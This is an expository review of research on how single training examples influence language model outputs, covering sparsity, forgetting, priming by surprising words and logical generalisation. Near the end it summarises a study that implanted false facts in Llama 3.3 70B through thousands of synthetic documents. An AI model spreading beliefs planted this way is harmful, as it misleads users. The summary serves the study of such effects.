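Gradient similarity best predicts influence for a single short training step, if it accounts for gradient length and the optimiser. For groups of examples, a model trained on measured effects can do better. But neither can independently test whether influence fades with distance in meaning, because both come from how the model learns. Among measures that are independent of it, word overlap did slightly better than embeddings on average, but both were weak predictors.

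Meaning may matter more in larger models. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With larger models and longer training, the passages their method ranked as most influential were more likely to state the fact.

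## Whether one example affects few outputs or many

A fine-tuning example could affect texts less the more they differ from it in meaning, yet still slightly affect almost every text. Matelsky and colleagues therefore list sparsity as a separate property, meaning that most examples should be uninformative about most others. In their fine-tuned copies of Phi-3, however, influence was dense, with single examples affecting many others. Much of this influence may have come from one shift shared by all the texts. Dense influence is also not always a flaw, because a good learner should sometimes change many outputs at once.

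### Two measures of sparsity

A row of the influence matrix is sparse if fine-tuning on that example noticeably changes only a few texts. Two numbers make this more precise:

spread = number of texts whose loss changes by more than a threshold ÷ number of texts tested

concentration = total change in the most affected 1% of texts ÷ total change in all texts

Both measures ignore the sign of the change. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on one sentence and tests it on 1,000 texts. Ten texts change by 0.10 and the other 990 change by 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, the spread is 1%, so the effect looks very sparse. But the concentration is only about 50%, because the 990 tiny changes add up to about as much as the ten large ones. With a threshold of 0.0005, the spread would be 100%, so a spread figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. Concentration needs a baseline for comparison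 instead. It would be 1% if every text changed equally, and about 3.6% if the changes were normally distributed noise.

Applied to a column, the same measures show how many training examples one output depends on. This can differ from how many outputs one example affects. If 1,000 examples all change the same one of 1,000 texts and no others, each example affects only 0.1% of the texts, but that text depends on all 1,000 examples. In a large training set, even a small share can be many examples. An output that depends on 0.01% of a billion training examples depends on 100,000 of them.

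### Dense influence in Phi-3

Matelsky and colleagues drew histograms of the entries in their matrices. After fine-tuning, the values were widely spread and mostly positive, so training on one sentence usually made the others more likely. When they put the same sentences in the prompt, the values were closer together, with a tail of negative values that fine-tuning did not produce. They concluded that the fine-tuned model did not use relevant knowledge more than irrelevant or even contrary statements.

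The widths of the two histograms are hard to compare because the width after fine-tuning depends on the learning rate. Halving the rate would make the histogram about half as wide without making the influence any sparser. The signs of the values are more informative, since a small change in the rate shouldn't affect them.

The paper gives no threshold or figure for concentration, and its test sets make sparse influence unlikely. The template sets are small, and nearly all the entries in each are about the same few nouns. After training on one entry, even an ideal learner should change its predictions for most of the set. Averaging over ten draws of made-up words could also hide sparsity. If each draw had one large influence value in a different place, the average would show ten smaller ones.

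Matelsky and colleagues interpret the histogram as evidence that models use both relevant and irrelevant information when responding. But each copy of Phi-3 had learned only one entry, so none had to select among several new facts.

The transitivity matrix also had horizontal and vertical bands, some of which could come from the procedure. An entry with two sentences may produce a horizontal band because it takes two training steps. A short text full of unlikely word fragments may produce a vertical band because almost any training on similar words lowers its per-token loss.

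### Which older examples a model forgets

Much larger tables also have simple patterns. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, studied forgetting, measured mainly as the rise in a model's loss on older text after it learns something new. This measure is empirical influence with the sign reversed, except that each row of their table represents a whole task instead of one example. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on each of 85 tasks, for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step, and measured the change in loss on 141,876 chunks of its pretraining data.

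They then approximated the table with tables of low rank. In a table of rank 1, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Each task would then have an overall strength and each old text an overall fragility, so the same texts would be harmed most whatever the model learned. A table of rank 3 is the sum of three such tables, so it can represent some cases where a task harms particular texts.

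The rank-1 approximation accounted for more than half of the variation in the table (R² above 0.5) for both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and the rank-3 approximation accounted for more than 69%. For OLMo-7B, the rank-3 approximation replaces 12 million entries with about 426,000 numbers.

With 19 tasks, a rank-3 fit gave an R² above 0.88 for Pythia and MPT, about 0.75 for OLMo-7B and about 0.65 for OLMo2. Jin and Ren conclude that forgetting follows more complicated patterns in more recent and capable models. Raising the learning rate from two millionths to five millionths increased the R² for OLMo-7B from 0.75 to 0.96, but the model also forgot substantially more of everything. An overly large learning rate can therefore make influence look more uniform.

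The patterns were simple but hard to explain. For example, OLMo-7B forgot less of StackOverflow pages when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. In OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren compared forgetting with four measures of similarity between a task and an old text, including word overlap and the dot product of gradients. No correlation exceeded 0.1 in absolute value. The weak result for gradients doesn't contradict the first-order formula, which applies to one short step, not 1,000.

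Forgetting may follow a simpler pattern when the new data falls outside the range of the training data. In a smaller experiment, Jin and Ren trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on a new rotation. A rank-1 table fit the forgetting with an R² above 0.8 when the new rotations fell outside the original range, but only about 0.5 when they fell inside it. If language models behave similarly, unfamiliar material, such as sentences about klarbus, might be especially likely to cause a broad, shared change.

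### A shared shift plus specific effects

A dense table can contain very few specific effects. Suppose that four fine-tuning runs had these influences on four other texts (the numbers are invented):

| Fine-tuned on | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Example B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Example C | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
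| Example D | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Column average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

To remove the shared part, subtract the row average and the column average from each entry, then add back the overall average of 0.14, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. For example B and text 3, this gives 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.09. The full result is:

| Fine-tuned on | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
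|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Example B | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Example C | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Example D | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

Every entry in the first table is above 0.05, but only one in the second is. The original numbers are the sum of a row effect and a column effect, plus an extra 0.16 for example B and text 3. The extra 0.16 appears as 0.09 in the second table because it also raised the averages, which made the other entries in its row and column negative. With 100 rows and 100 columns, it would appear as 0.157.

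The row and column effects together have rank 2, and the extra effect raises the rank to 3. Many unrelated specific effects would usually give the table a high rank, so a good low-rank fit suggests that such effects account for little of the variation. They could still matter most, as when a new fact changes the answer to one question.

Fine-tuning on a klarbu sentence could produce this kind of table if it made short, definition-like sentences more likely in general and affected only a few sentences because of what they mean. In the gradient formula, if all the texts' gradients share a component in different amounts, the dot product of any two gradients includes the product of their amounts. These products add a rank-1 table to the influence matrix. With a short step of plain gradient descent, a text that has a strong horizontal band for this reason should have an equally strong vertical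 one.

Indirect evidence supports a shared shift in style or format. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an answer format aligned examples' gradients more than sharing a task did. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the hypothesis that a chatbot's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while fine-tuning on instructions mainly teaches style and format. The evidence was a 65-billion-parameter model that came close to GPT-4 in a human evaluation after fine-tuning on 1,000 curated examples. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring, most fine-tuning examples had a positive average influence on the validation data, as estimated by gradient dot products. A shared shift would produce this result, but a few large effects on specific validation examples could also make the average positive.

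No published study seems to have split a matrix of single-example influences into a shared part and a sparse remainder. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) comes closest, with an experiment that fine-tuned models on one wrongly answered question at a time. The models then forgot between 1% and 10% of the older examples they had previously got right, which were drawn from a sample of 3,600.

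Jin and Ren tried to predict which old examples a model would forget after learning a new question. One method used only how often each old example had been forgotten after the model learned other questions. A second method also compared the old example with the new question. With full fine-tuning of FLAN-T5-Large, the first method had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) of 48.4, and the second had 51.5. For BART0, the scores were 55.8 and 67.2. So some old examples were easily forgotten whatever the model learned, but the new question also mattered, especially for BART0. Both methods made many errors, and the scores don't show whether the effects they failed to predict fall on few outputs or many.

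Counting changed answers can also make dense influence look sparse. In one case, FLAN-T5 learned the answer to a question about types of research and then wrongly changed its answer about whether two questions on losing weight were duplicates. Before training, the raw score for "duplicates" was 0.07 above the score for "not". Training lowered the "duplicates" score by 0.40 and the "not" score by 0.26, which put "not" ahead by 0.07. The same shift would not have changed an answer that led by more than 0.14, so a small change across many examples may flip only the few answers that were nearly tied.

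The klarbu experiment includes a control, which is training on "a skimoy is a krombom". Subtracting the effects of that training from those of training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" should remove most of the shift due to sentence form. If the remaining influence fell on only a few texts, the density of the original influence would be little evidence of how the model handles facts.

### How many training texts one output depends on

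In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much individual pretraining sequences affected a model's outputs. They scanned more than 5 million sequences for a model with 52 billion parameters and examined the 500 highest-scoring sequences for each output. For most outputs, these scores roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of influence makes sequences rarer by the same factor. Very influential sequences are therefore rare, but much more common than they would be in a bell-shaped distribution.

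For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. This is much more concentrated than random noise would be, but the top 1% still includes 50,000 of the 5 million sequences.

The absolute scores also suggest that the model learned each output from the combined contributions of many sequences, as Grosse and colleagues concluded. A score of 1 means adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by e, about 2.7. For the eight outputs they plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The outputs were far too unlikely for one or a few such increases to explain them.

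Small models may depend more on single texts than large models do. In one comic output, Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and Nickelback is the official government band. For a model with 810 million parameters, a passage about Nickelback had a score of 2.57, enough to make the answer 13 times as likely. The passage shown for the 52-billion-parameter model, a political satire, had a score of 0.096, which would make the answer only 10% more likely. However, these are selected examples, and they don't systematically compare how concentrated influence is in models of different sizes.

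The percentages count only positive influence. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this makes influence look less concentrated than it is. Suppose one sequence has an influence of +1, while 1,000 others have +0.001 each and another 1,000 have −0.001 each. The small influences cancel, so the net effect comes entirely from the first sequence, but that sequence accounts for only half of the positive influence.

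Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found similar power laws in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents for their influence on answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. Relative to the amount of information in the answers, individual documents usually influenced the mathematical answers less than the factual ones. This suggests that the models relied on a more general set of documents for reasoning than for recalling facts.

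Influence on the 35-billion-parameter model was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the difference could be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top-ranked document was unrelated to the question.

The heavy tail is hard to interpret because some of the concentration in unscaled scores may reflect gradient length rather than relevance. In later work, Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled their gradients to length 1 so that a few unusually large ones would not dominate the scores. After rescaling, no score can exceed 1, and a sequence can't rank highly just because its gradient is long. The evidence that influential texts matter as a group is firmer, at least for grammar. Dai and colleagues found that removing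 the most influential indirect examples of a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

### When broad influence is desirable

Learning a general rule should affect many outputs. If a model learns that all pimjons have a greev, its predictions should change for every kind of pimjon. If it only memorised the sentence, the example's influence would be sparser, but the model would have learned less. Selectivity is therefore a more useful requirement than sparsity. Most of an example's influence should fall on relevant texts, however many there are.

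Ruis and colleagues found that a document that helped with one mathematics problem tended to help with others that used the same procedure on different numbers. Documents rarely had similar influence across factual questions. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, documents explaining the method appeared 51 times in the 35-billion-parameter model's top-100 lists. Eight documents accounted for all 51 appearances, so each helped with about six questions on average. In the smaller model, 18 documents accounted for 38 appearances, or about two each. Similar formatting explained some of the shared influence, but control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents in this way.

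Influence can also be too narrow. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues, who added made-up words to a model's training data. The model learned the grammar of a new word from direct examples such as "[word] loves herself", but not from indirect ones such as "[word] helping the child loves herself".

How many outputs an example should affect may depend on what the model has already learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, a dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, as the network learned to separate mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about sparrows worse.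 Retraining without the dog example confirmed this reversal.

Language models may also learn what many examples have in common before they learn more specific things. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether each example moved a model's weights towards or away from their final values. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, only about 0–1% of examples moved the weights away during most of the first 70,000 training steps, compared with 8–10% near the end, at 143,000 steps. These results are about weights, not outputs, but they suggest that examples push in a common direction for much of training and conflict more often towards the end. Fine-tuning starts after that point, so if one new sentence has a broad positive influence, the cause is more likely to be an unfamiliar format or vocabulary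 than the kind of general learning that happens early in training.

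## Whether noisy, surprising or reworded examples have too much influence

Matelsky and colleagues also wanted influence to be robust to noise. That covers several demands, and a learner can meet one while failing another:

- A corrupted example should teach the model less than a clean one.
- Clean examples should affect noisy ones more than noisy examples affect clean ones.
- A change of wording that leaves the meaning alone should not change what the model learns.

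The wording of an example influences language models more than it should. Surprising words, which are sometimes a sign of error, also tend to spread into more contexts than predictable words do. But models can learn to give less weight to a source that has often been wrong.

### Noisy digits and wrong labels

Equal influence between clean and noisy examples doesn't show that a network learns as much from bad data as from good. Suppose that training on a clean image of a 7 lowers the loss on another clean 7 by 0.30, while training on a noisy 7 lowers it by only 0.10. Suppose also that training on the clean image lowers the loss on the noisy one by 0.10. The clean and noisy images then influence each other equally, as short steps of plain gradient descent require, but the network learns less from the noisy image, as it should.

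Matelsky and colleagues set two conflicting tests for their noisy digits. The imaginary network passes the test in equation 5, which requires it to learn less from a noisy digit than from a clean one, but fails the test in equation 6, which requires the difference to be zero.

Their result is just as hard to interpret. They write that noise had no influence on how much the network relied on a sample, but they also report that the difference in equation 6 was not zero, which it would have been if noise had made no difference. They don't give the average effects of clean and noisy digits, so we can't tell whether the network learned less from the noisy ones.

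Pixel noise leaves the label correct. When the label is wrong, a step of gradient descent tends to change the model more than it would with the right label. If a trained classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95, the residual for that label is 0.05. If someone instead attaches a label that the classifier gives a probability of 0.01, the residual is 0.99, so the step pushes about twenty times as hard towards the wrong label. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Nishida and colleagues, that mislabelled examples tend to have an unusually large influence on themselves.

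Making a model learn less from all surprising text would be a mistake, though. Nishida and colleagues sorted pretraining texts into five equal groups by perplexity and estimated how far each group moved the model's weights towards their final values. In the middle of training, the most surprising fifth accounted for about 25% of the rescaled total and the least surprising fifth for about 15%, so some of the surprising text must have been worth learning.

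### Surprising words turn up in the wrong places

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did the most detailed study of what one surprising text does to a language model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, they trained models on one short text at a time and checked whether a particular word from it then appeared where it didn't belong. They call this effect priming, after the term in psychology.

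For example, one text says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The model also began to describe sand and human skin as vermilion, although the text has nothing to do with either.

The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate most of Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 texts. The collection has four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods) with three keywords each, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Each of the 12 keywords appears in 110 texts, ten from each of 11 categories. The categories include plain facts, deliberately boring stories, fantastical tales, randomly shuffled words and false encyclopedia entries, such as one in which a compass needle points towards the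 nearest haggis.

The researchers taught a model each text by inserting it into an ordinary training run, where it replaced one of the eight examples in each batch. They repeated this for 20 consecutive batches when the other examples were instructions and responses, and for 40 when they were Wikipedia text. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate 50 times the one in the Phi-3 experiment. Each text had its own run, so each combination of model and training task needed 1,320 runs. The models were two sizes of PaLM-2, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2, Gemma-2b and Llama-7b.

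They then computed two scores. The memorisation score compares the keyword's probability after its original context, before and after training:

memorisation = P_after(keyword | original context) ÷ P_before(keyword | original context)

The priming score uses the same ratio for other openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and averages it over all of them:

priming = average over openings of [P_after(keyword | opening) ÷ P_before(keyword | opening)]

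A score of 1 means no change. The logarithm of the memorisation score is the fall in loss on the keyword, so it is the empirical influence of the text on its own last word. The priming score averages the ratios across openings before taking a logarithm, so one opening can dominate it. If the keyword's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 after one opening and stays the same after nine others, the priming score is about 101. A word can therefore have a high score while remaining very unlikely after almost every opening.

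### Predicting the spread before training

Sun and colleagues tested eight measurements made before training, including the text's length, its readability, the model's loss on it and the probability of the keyword in its context. The keyword's probability had the most robust correlation with priming. Learning the text usually caused priming when the model gave the keyword a probability below about 0.001, and caused very little above that threshold. The pattern held in all the model families, although they differ in design and training data.

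All 110 texts about "vermilion" use the same test openings and start from the same model, so their priming scores have the same denominator. The correlation within a keyword therefore can't come from some texts having a smaller starting probability to divide by. Differences in starting probability can affect the memorisation score, though, because a word that starts at 0.1 can become at most ten times as likely, while one that starts at 0.00001 can become 100,000 times as likely.

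Twenty consecutive batches is a lot of exposure for one text, so the team also tried spacing out the presentations. With one presentation every 20 batches, the relation between keyword probability and priming was already clear after three presentations, and it still held with gaps of up to 50 batches. When the team inserted two texts on different themes during the same run, each caused about as much priming as it did alone.

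After fine-tuning on a text about vermilion, the model was much less likely to use the word in answers about countries or jobs than in answers about colours, though some priming remained. In this respect, the text's influence faded with distance in meaning.

The relation was also much weaker when the models read the texts in a prompt instead of being trained on them, though it was still visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". The prompt was worded to encourage the texts' influence to spread, since it presented the story as true and as having many strange consequences.

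These results are relevant to noise because false and garbled texts often contain unlikely words. But the keyword's probability measures surprise rather than error. A true report of an unexpected discovery can also contain a word to which the model assigns a low probability in that context, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that training on the report would cause priming too.

### Two ways to reduce priming

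If keywords cause priming because they are unlikely, making them more likely should reduce the effect. To test this, Sun and colleagues rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, adding intermediate ideas to make the keyword more predictable. One original text claims that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first says that the banana is a bright red-orange instead of yellow, then that "vermilion" is a more accurate name for the colour.

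The rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original text. Some of the fall could be regression to the mean, because the team chose the texts with the highest scores, and extreme scores tend to be lower when measured again. But the intermediate steps reduced priming more than simple rewrites or added consequences did, which is better evidence than the fall alone that the steps themselves helped.

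The other method changed the update instead of the text. After training on a text, the team compared each weight with its value before the 20 batches, reversed the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. This reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Memorisation was largely intact, and PaLM-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

They found this by accident. Earlier work had shown that the largest changes are often enough to preserve what a model learned from a task, so they first tried keeping only the largest 15%, which preserved both memorisation and priming. Keeping only the next 15% reduced priming, which gave them the idea of dropping the largest changes. Dropping the largest 4% had only a mild effect.

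The percentages measure reductions in the score, not in how often a model makes a mistake. Halving a score of 100 still leaves the keyword 50 times as likely as before training, on average, while halving a score of 2 removes the priming entirely.

### Why surprise might matter

An obvious explanation is that a surprising word produces a larger gradient. In Ren and Sutherland's three-factor formula, the factor that depends on the training word is the residual. For the correct word, its size is 1 minus the word's probability:

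| Probability before training | Size of the residual for that word |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

The residual distinguishes words to which the model gives a high probability from words to which it doesn't. But it is nearly the same for a word with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.00001, and it doesn't change abruptly near the 0.001 threshold. Including the residuals for all the other words makes little difference. The total length of the residual vector is between 0.9 and 1.27 when the correct word has a probability of 0.1, and between 1 and 1.41 when its probability is close to zero, so the two lengths differ by a factor of at most about 1.6.

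*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that words the model is unsure of dominate fine-tuning. This explains why the first row of the table differs from the others, but to explain priming we need to know why the other rows differ from each other.

Surprise could matter more over many training steps. A word that starts at a probability of 0.1 soon becomes likely, and its residual shrinks. A word that starts at 0.00001 gets nearly full-strength updates for longer, because its log-odds must rise by 13.7 to reach a probability of 0.9, compared with 4.4 for the first word. If some of each update spreads to other contexts, the less likely word should cause more priming.

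Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether priming rose together with memorisation over the first five gradient steps. It did in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2 also behaved differently, despite having the same architecture. They conclude that the mechanism "still eludes us".

The remaining factor that could differ between texts is the kernel, which determines how much a push in one context affects another. Perhaps when "vermilion" is already somewhat likely in a context, training can adjust weights that matter mainly there, but when it isn't, training has to make the word more likely after any mention of colour. The experiments don't test this explanation, though it would be compatible with the residuals being nearly equal.

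Some fine-tuning methods avoid the problem by not training on surprising words. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) proposes leaving high-perplexity tokens out of the loss. It also uses this filter to reproduce the gains from training a model on its own outputs, which suggests that those gains come largely from the text being unsurprising. But the filter is poorly suited to teaching new facts, because it removes the tokens that carry the fact in a sentence like "a klarbu is a pimjon".

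### The same task in other words

Phi-3's influence values varied greatly with the choice of made-up words. Matelsky and colleagues don't break down this "massive variance", so we can't tell how much comes from spelling and how much from chance resemblance to real words. Averaging over ten draws gives a steadier matrix, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a new product name has only that one name and can't average.

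In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used whole tasks in real language to test whether the wording of the instruction that accompanies each training example matters. They fine-tuned a model on one task and then on a second. For the second task, they used either the original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of similar length, which gave 21 versions of the model. They tested each version on both tasks and on a third that it had never trained on. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat and two sizes of Qwen3.

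On the second task, all 21 versions scored about the same. On the other two they were far apart. In one sequence of tasks, the gap between the best and worst paraphrases was 156% of the original instruction's score for the earlier task, and 110% for the unseen one. Two of the paraphrases were:

- "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review"
- "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review"

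With the first, the model scored 65% lower on the earlier task and 55% lower on the unseen task than it did with the original instruction. With the second, it scored 91% higher on the earlier task and 52% higher on the unseen task. A developer who tested only the summaries would not have noticed a difference.

Shi and colleagues tested each version with the same paraphrase it had trained on. Those near-equal results on the trained task therefore show that a model can learn the task from any of the wordings, but not that it learns the same thing from each.

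They then compared ten measurements across 15 pairs of training tasks to find which best predicted the wording that would do the least damage, much as Sun and colleagues had looked for a predictor of priming. The best predictor was the model's loss on the correct answers before training. Paraphrases with a lower starting loss led to less forgetting and better results on unseen tasks. Random variation between runs could have produced some of the spread among the 21 versions, but it couldn't explain why starting loss predicts the outcome.

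Shi and colleagues turned this into a method that generates 20 paraphrases and trains with the one with the lowest loss. It raised average performance by 0.16 to 4.93 points in every comparison they report. Forgetting or performance on unseen tasks got slightly worse in several cases, although they describe the improvements as universal. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss lowered average performance each time.

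Their explanation is closer to the gradient formula than any available for priming. In Llama-2-7b-chat, paraphrases with a lower loss had gradients more similar in direction to those for the other two tasks, so a step on the new task was less likely to raise the loss on those tasks. This doesn't explain why a clearer instruction should align the gradients. Shi and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes the model store more of the task in its weights, where the new material can interfere with other abilities.

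These models trained for ten epochs on full datasets, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about the influence of a single example. But the experiment shows that rewording the examples can change the side effects of training while the model still learns what was intended. An influence matrix containing only texts from the new task would not capture this change.

### Learning which sources to trust

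In the experiments described so far, nothing indicated to the models that a text was unreliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that added such a signal. The team replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions about them. The training data also included definitions of the aliases, such as one saying that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers to the questions, and those with the other never did.

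The second round of training included definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions about those aliases. When the team then asked the model about the people behind the new aliases, it did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 seeds. Because the tags had no meaning before the experiment, the model must have learned in the first round which kind of definition was useful.

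The model's training losses on the two kinds of definition were essentially the same, but it used one kind more than the other when answering questions. In an influence matrix, the diagonal entries for the two kinds would look alike, and the difference would appear only in the columns for the questions.

Before the second round, definitions with the reliable tag also had gradients more similar to those of the matching questions than definitions with the unreliable tag did. For a short step of plain gradient descent, greater similarity means more influence. This selectivity is compatible with symmetry, because an unreliable tag can reduce the influence between a definition and a question in both directions.

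Trust in the reliable tag doesn't fully explain the results. When the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one, and they couldn't explain why. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. It weakened as batches got larger and effectively disappeared when each step used nearly all the data, although the model's general performance also fell. The team reproduced it in a small model trained from scratch and in an image classifier, but always with artificial data.

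Models may pick up similar preferences from ordinary pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with two conflicting versions of each person's life. One version might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version in a given style, with 50% meaning no preference.

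The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 63.9% of the time, and to a social media version 60.7% of the time. It preferred well-spelled biographies to badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. This is the closest equivalent in text to requiring that a corrupted example teach less, and the model met that requirement only weakly. Its preference for good spelling was strong for birth dates (74.5%) and absent for university subjects (48.1%). The test sentences were correctly spelled, which may have favoured the well-spelled texts. Li and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for the style results by repeating the test with sentences written like a novel and finding that the model still preferred the newspaper version.

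They think models learn to prefer the kinds of text that agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they added biographies of other people in which neutral texts agreed with the newspaper and novel versions equally often. The preference for newspapers vanished. When the neutral texts agreed with the novels nine times as often as with the newspapers, the preference reversed.

Later work found no such effect from naming respected sources. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact. The model learned the facts equally well whether the documents were revised to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken learning on some tests, but it changed more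 than how authoritative the documents seemed.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the earlier experiments, the training data contained conflicts, and one kind of source was right more often. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the documents about a fact agreed, so the new data contained no competing version that the model could learn instead.

Slocum and colleagues also found that the more surprising a false claim was, the less the model came to treat it as true. For 24 false facts, the probability the model gave to the false answer before training predicted how firmly it would adopt the fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. This can still be consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that surprising words spread further, because a word can spread without the model accepting the claim it came from.

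Slocum and colleagues saw a similar separation in their models. Without precautions, the models sometimes brought up the implanted subject in answers to distantly related questions. When asked what they had recently been trained on, the models named the subject about equally often whether the question described it as true or false. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced these intrusions. Starting every synthetic document with a special marker, excluded from the loss, reduced them further on most tests and had little effect on how deeply the models held the false belief.

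## Whether influence follows direction, chains and negation, in weights and in the prompt

The remaining properties on Matelsky and colleagues' list are about logic. After learning that a klarbu is a pimjon and that all pimjons have a greev, a model should assign a higher probability to "a klarbu has a greev", and this increase should be larger than any increase for the sentence's denial. Phi-3 failed tests of this kind after brief fine-tuning. Other models trained on made-up facts for much longer often failed too, although they could usually draw the conclusion when the facts were in the prompt.

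### Turning logic into comparisons

Training on made-up words makes almost any sentence with those words more likely, so a test of logic should compare sentences that share their words. The "belongs to" templates in the 2024 appendix include an entry with two premises: "A belongs to the set of B", and the same statement about B and C. Each letter stands for a made-up word. After fine-tuning on both premises, a researcher can compute two margins:

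direction margin = influence on "A belongs to C" − influence on "C belongs to A"

negation margin = influence on "A belongs to C" − influence on "A does not belong to C"

Both should be positive, but a positive margin doesn't prove that the model combined the premises. In the premises, A appears only at the start of a sentence and C only at the end, just as they do in the conclusion. A model that learned nothing except where each word tends to appear would therefore favour the conclusion over its reverse. A useful control replaces the second premise with "D belongs to the set of C", which keeps A and C in the same positions but breaks the link between them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

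| Test sentence | Influence of linked premises | Influence of unlinked premises |
|---|---|---|
| A belongs to C | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| C belongs to A | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| A does not belong to C | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Direction margin | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Negation margin | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Only the differences between the columns, 0.03 for direction and 0.02 for negation, are evidence that the link mattered. The 2024 templates have no unlinked premises. The "belongs to" set also lacks the reversed conclusion, "C belongs to A", although the paper reports a result for that conclusion. The causal templates are better for testing direction because they include both "Whenever A happens, it causes Z to happen" and its reverse.

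The phrase "belongs to" is also ambiguous. If it means set membership, the conclusion doesn't follow. Rex belongs to the set of dogs, and the dog belongs to the set of species, but Rex isn't a species. The conclusion follows only if each premise means that everything in the first group is also in the second. The klarbu sentences are clearer, because "all pimjons have a greev" clearly applies to klarbus.

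### What Phi-3 learned from the premises

Matelsky and colleagues report that Phi-3 did not favour the right conclusion in any of these cases:

| Trained on | Result |
|---|---|
| "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" | "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A" were equally likely |
| A chain of causes from A to Z, or part of it | "A causes Z" was no more likely than "Z causes A" |
| "A belongs to B" and "B belongs to C" | "A belongs to C" was no more likely than its denial or its reverse |
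| "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev" | "a klarbu has a greev" and its denial both barely changed |

The results for direction are odd because learning the positions of the words should have been enough to favour "A causes Z". Perhaps the training was too brief to teach even that. The paper also presents the results as heat maps and descriptions, without margins, so a small preference could have gone unnoticed. The results for negation are less surprising, given the earlier finding that facts and their negations have very similar gradients.

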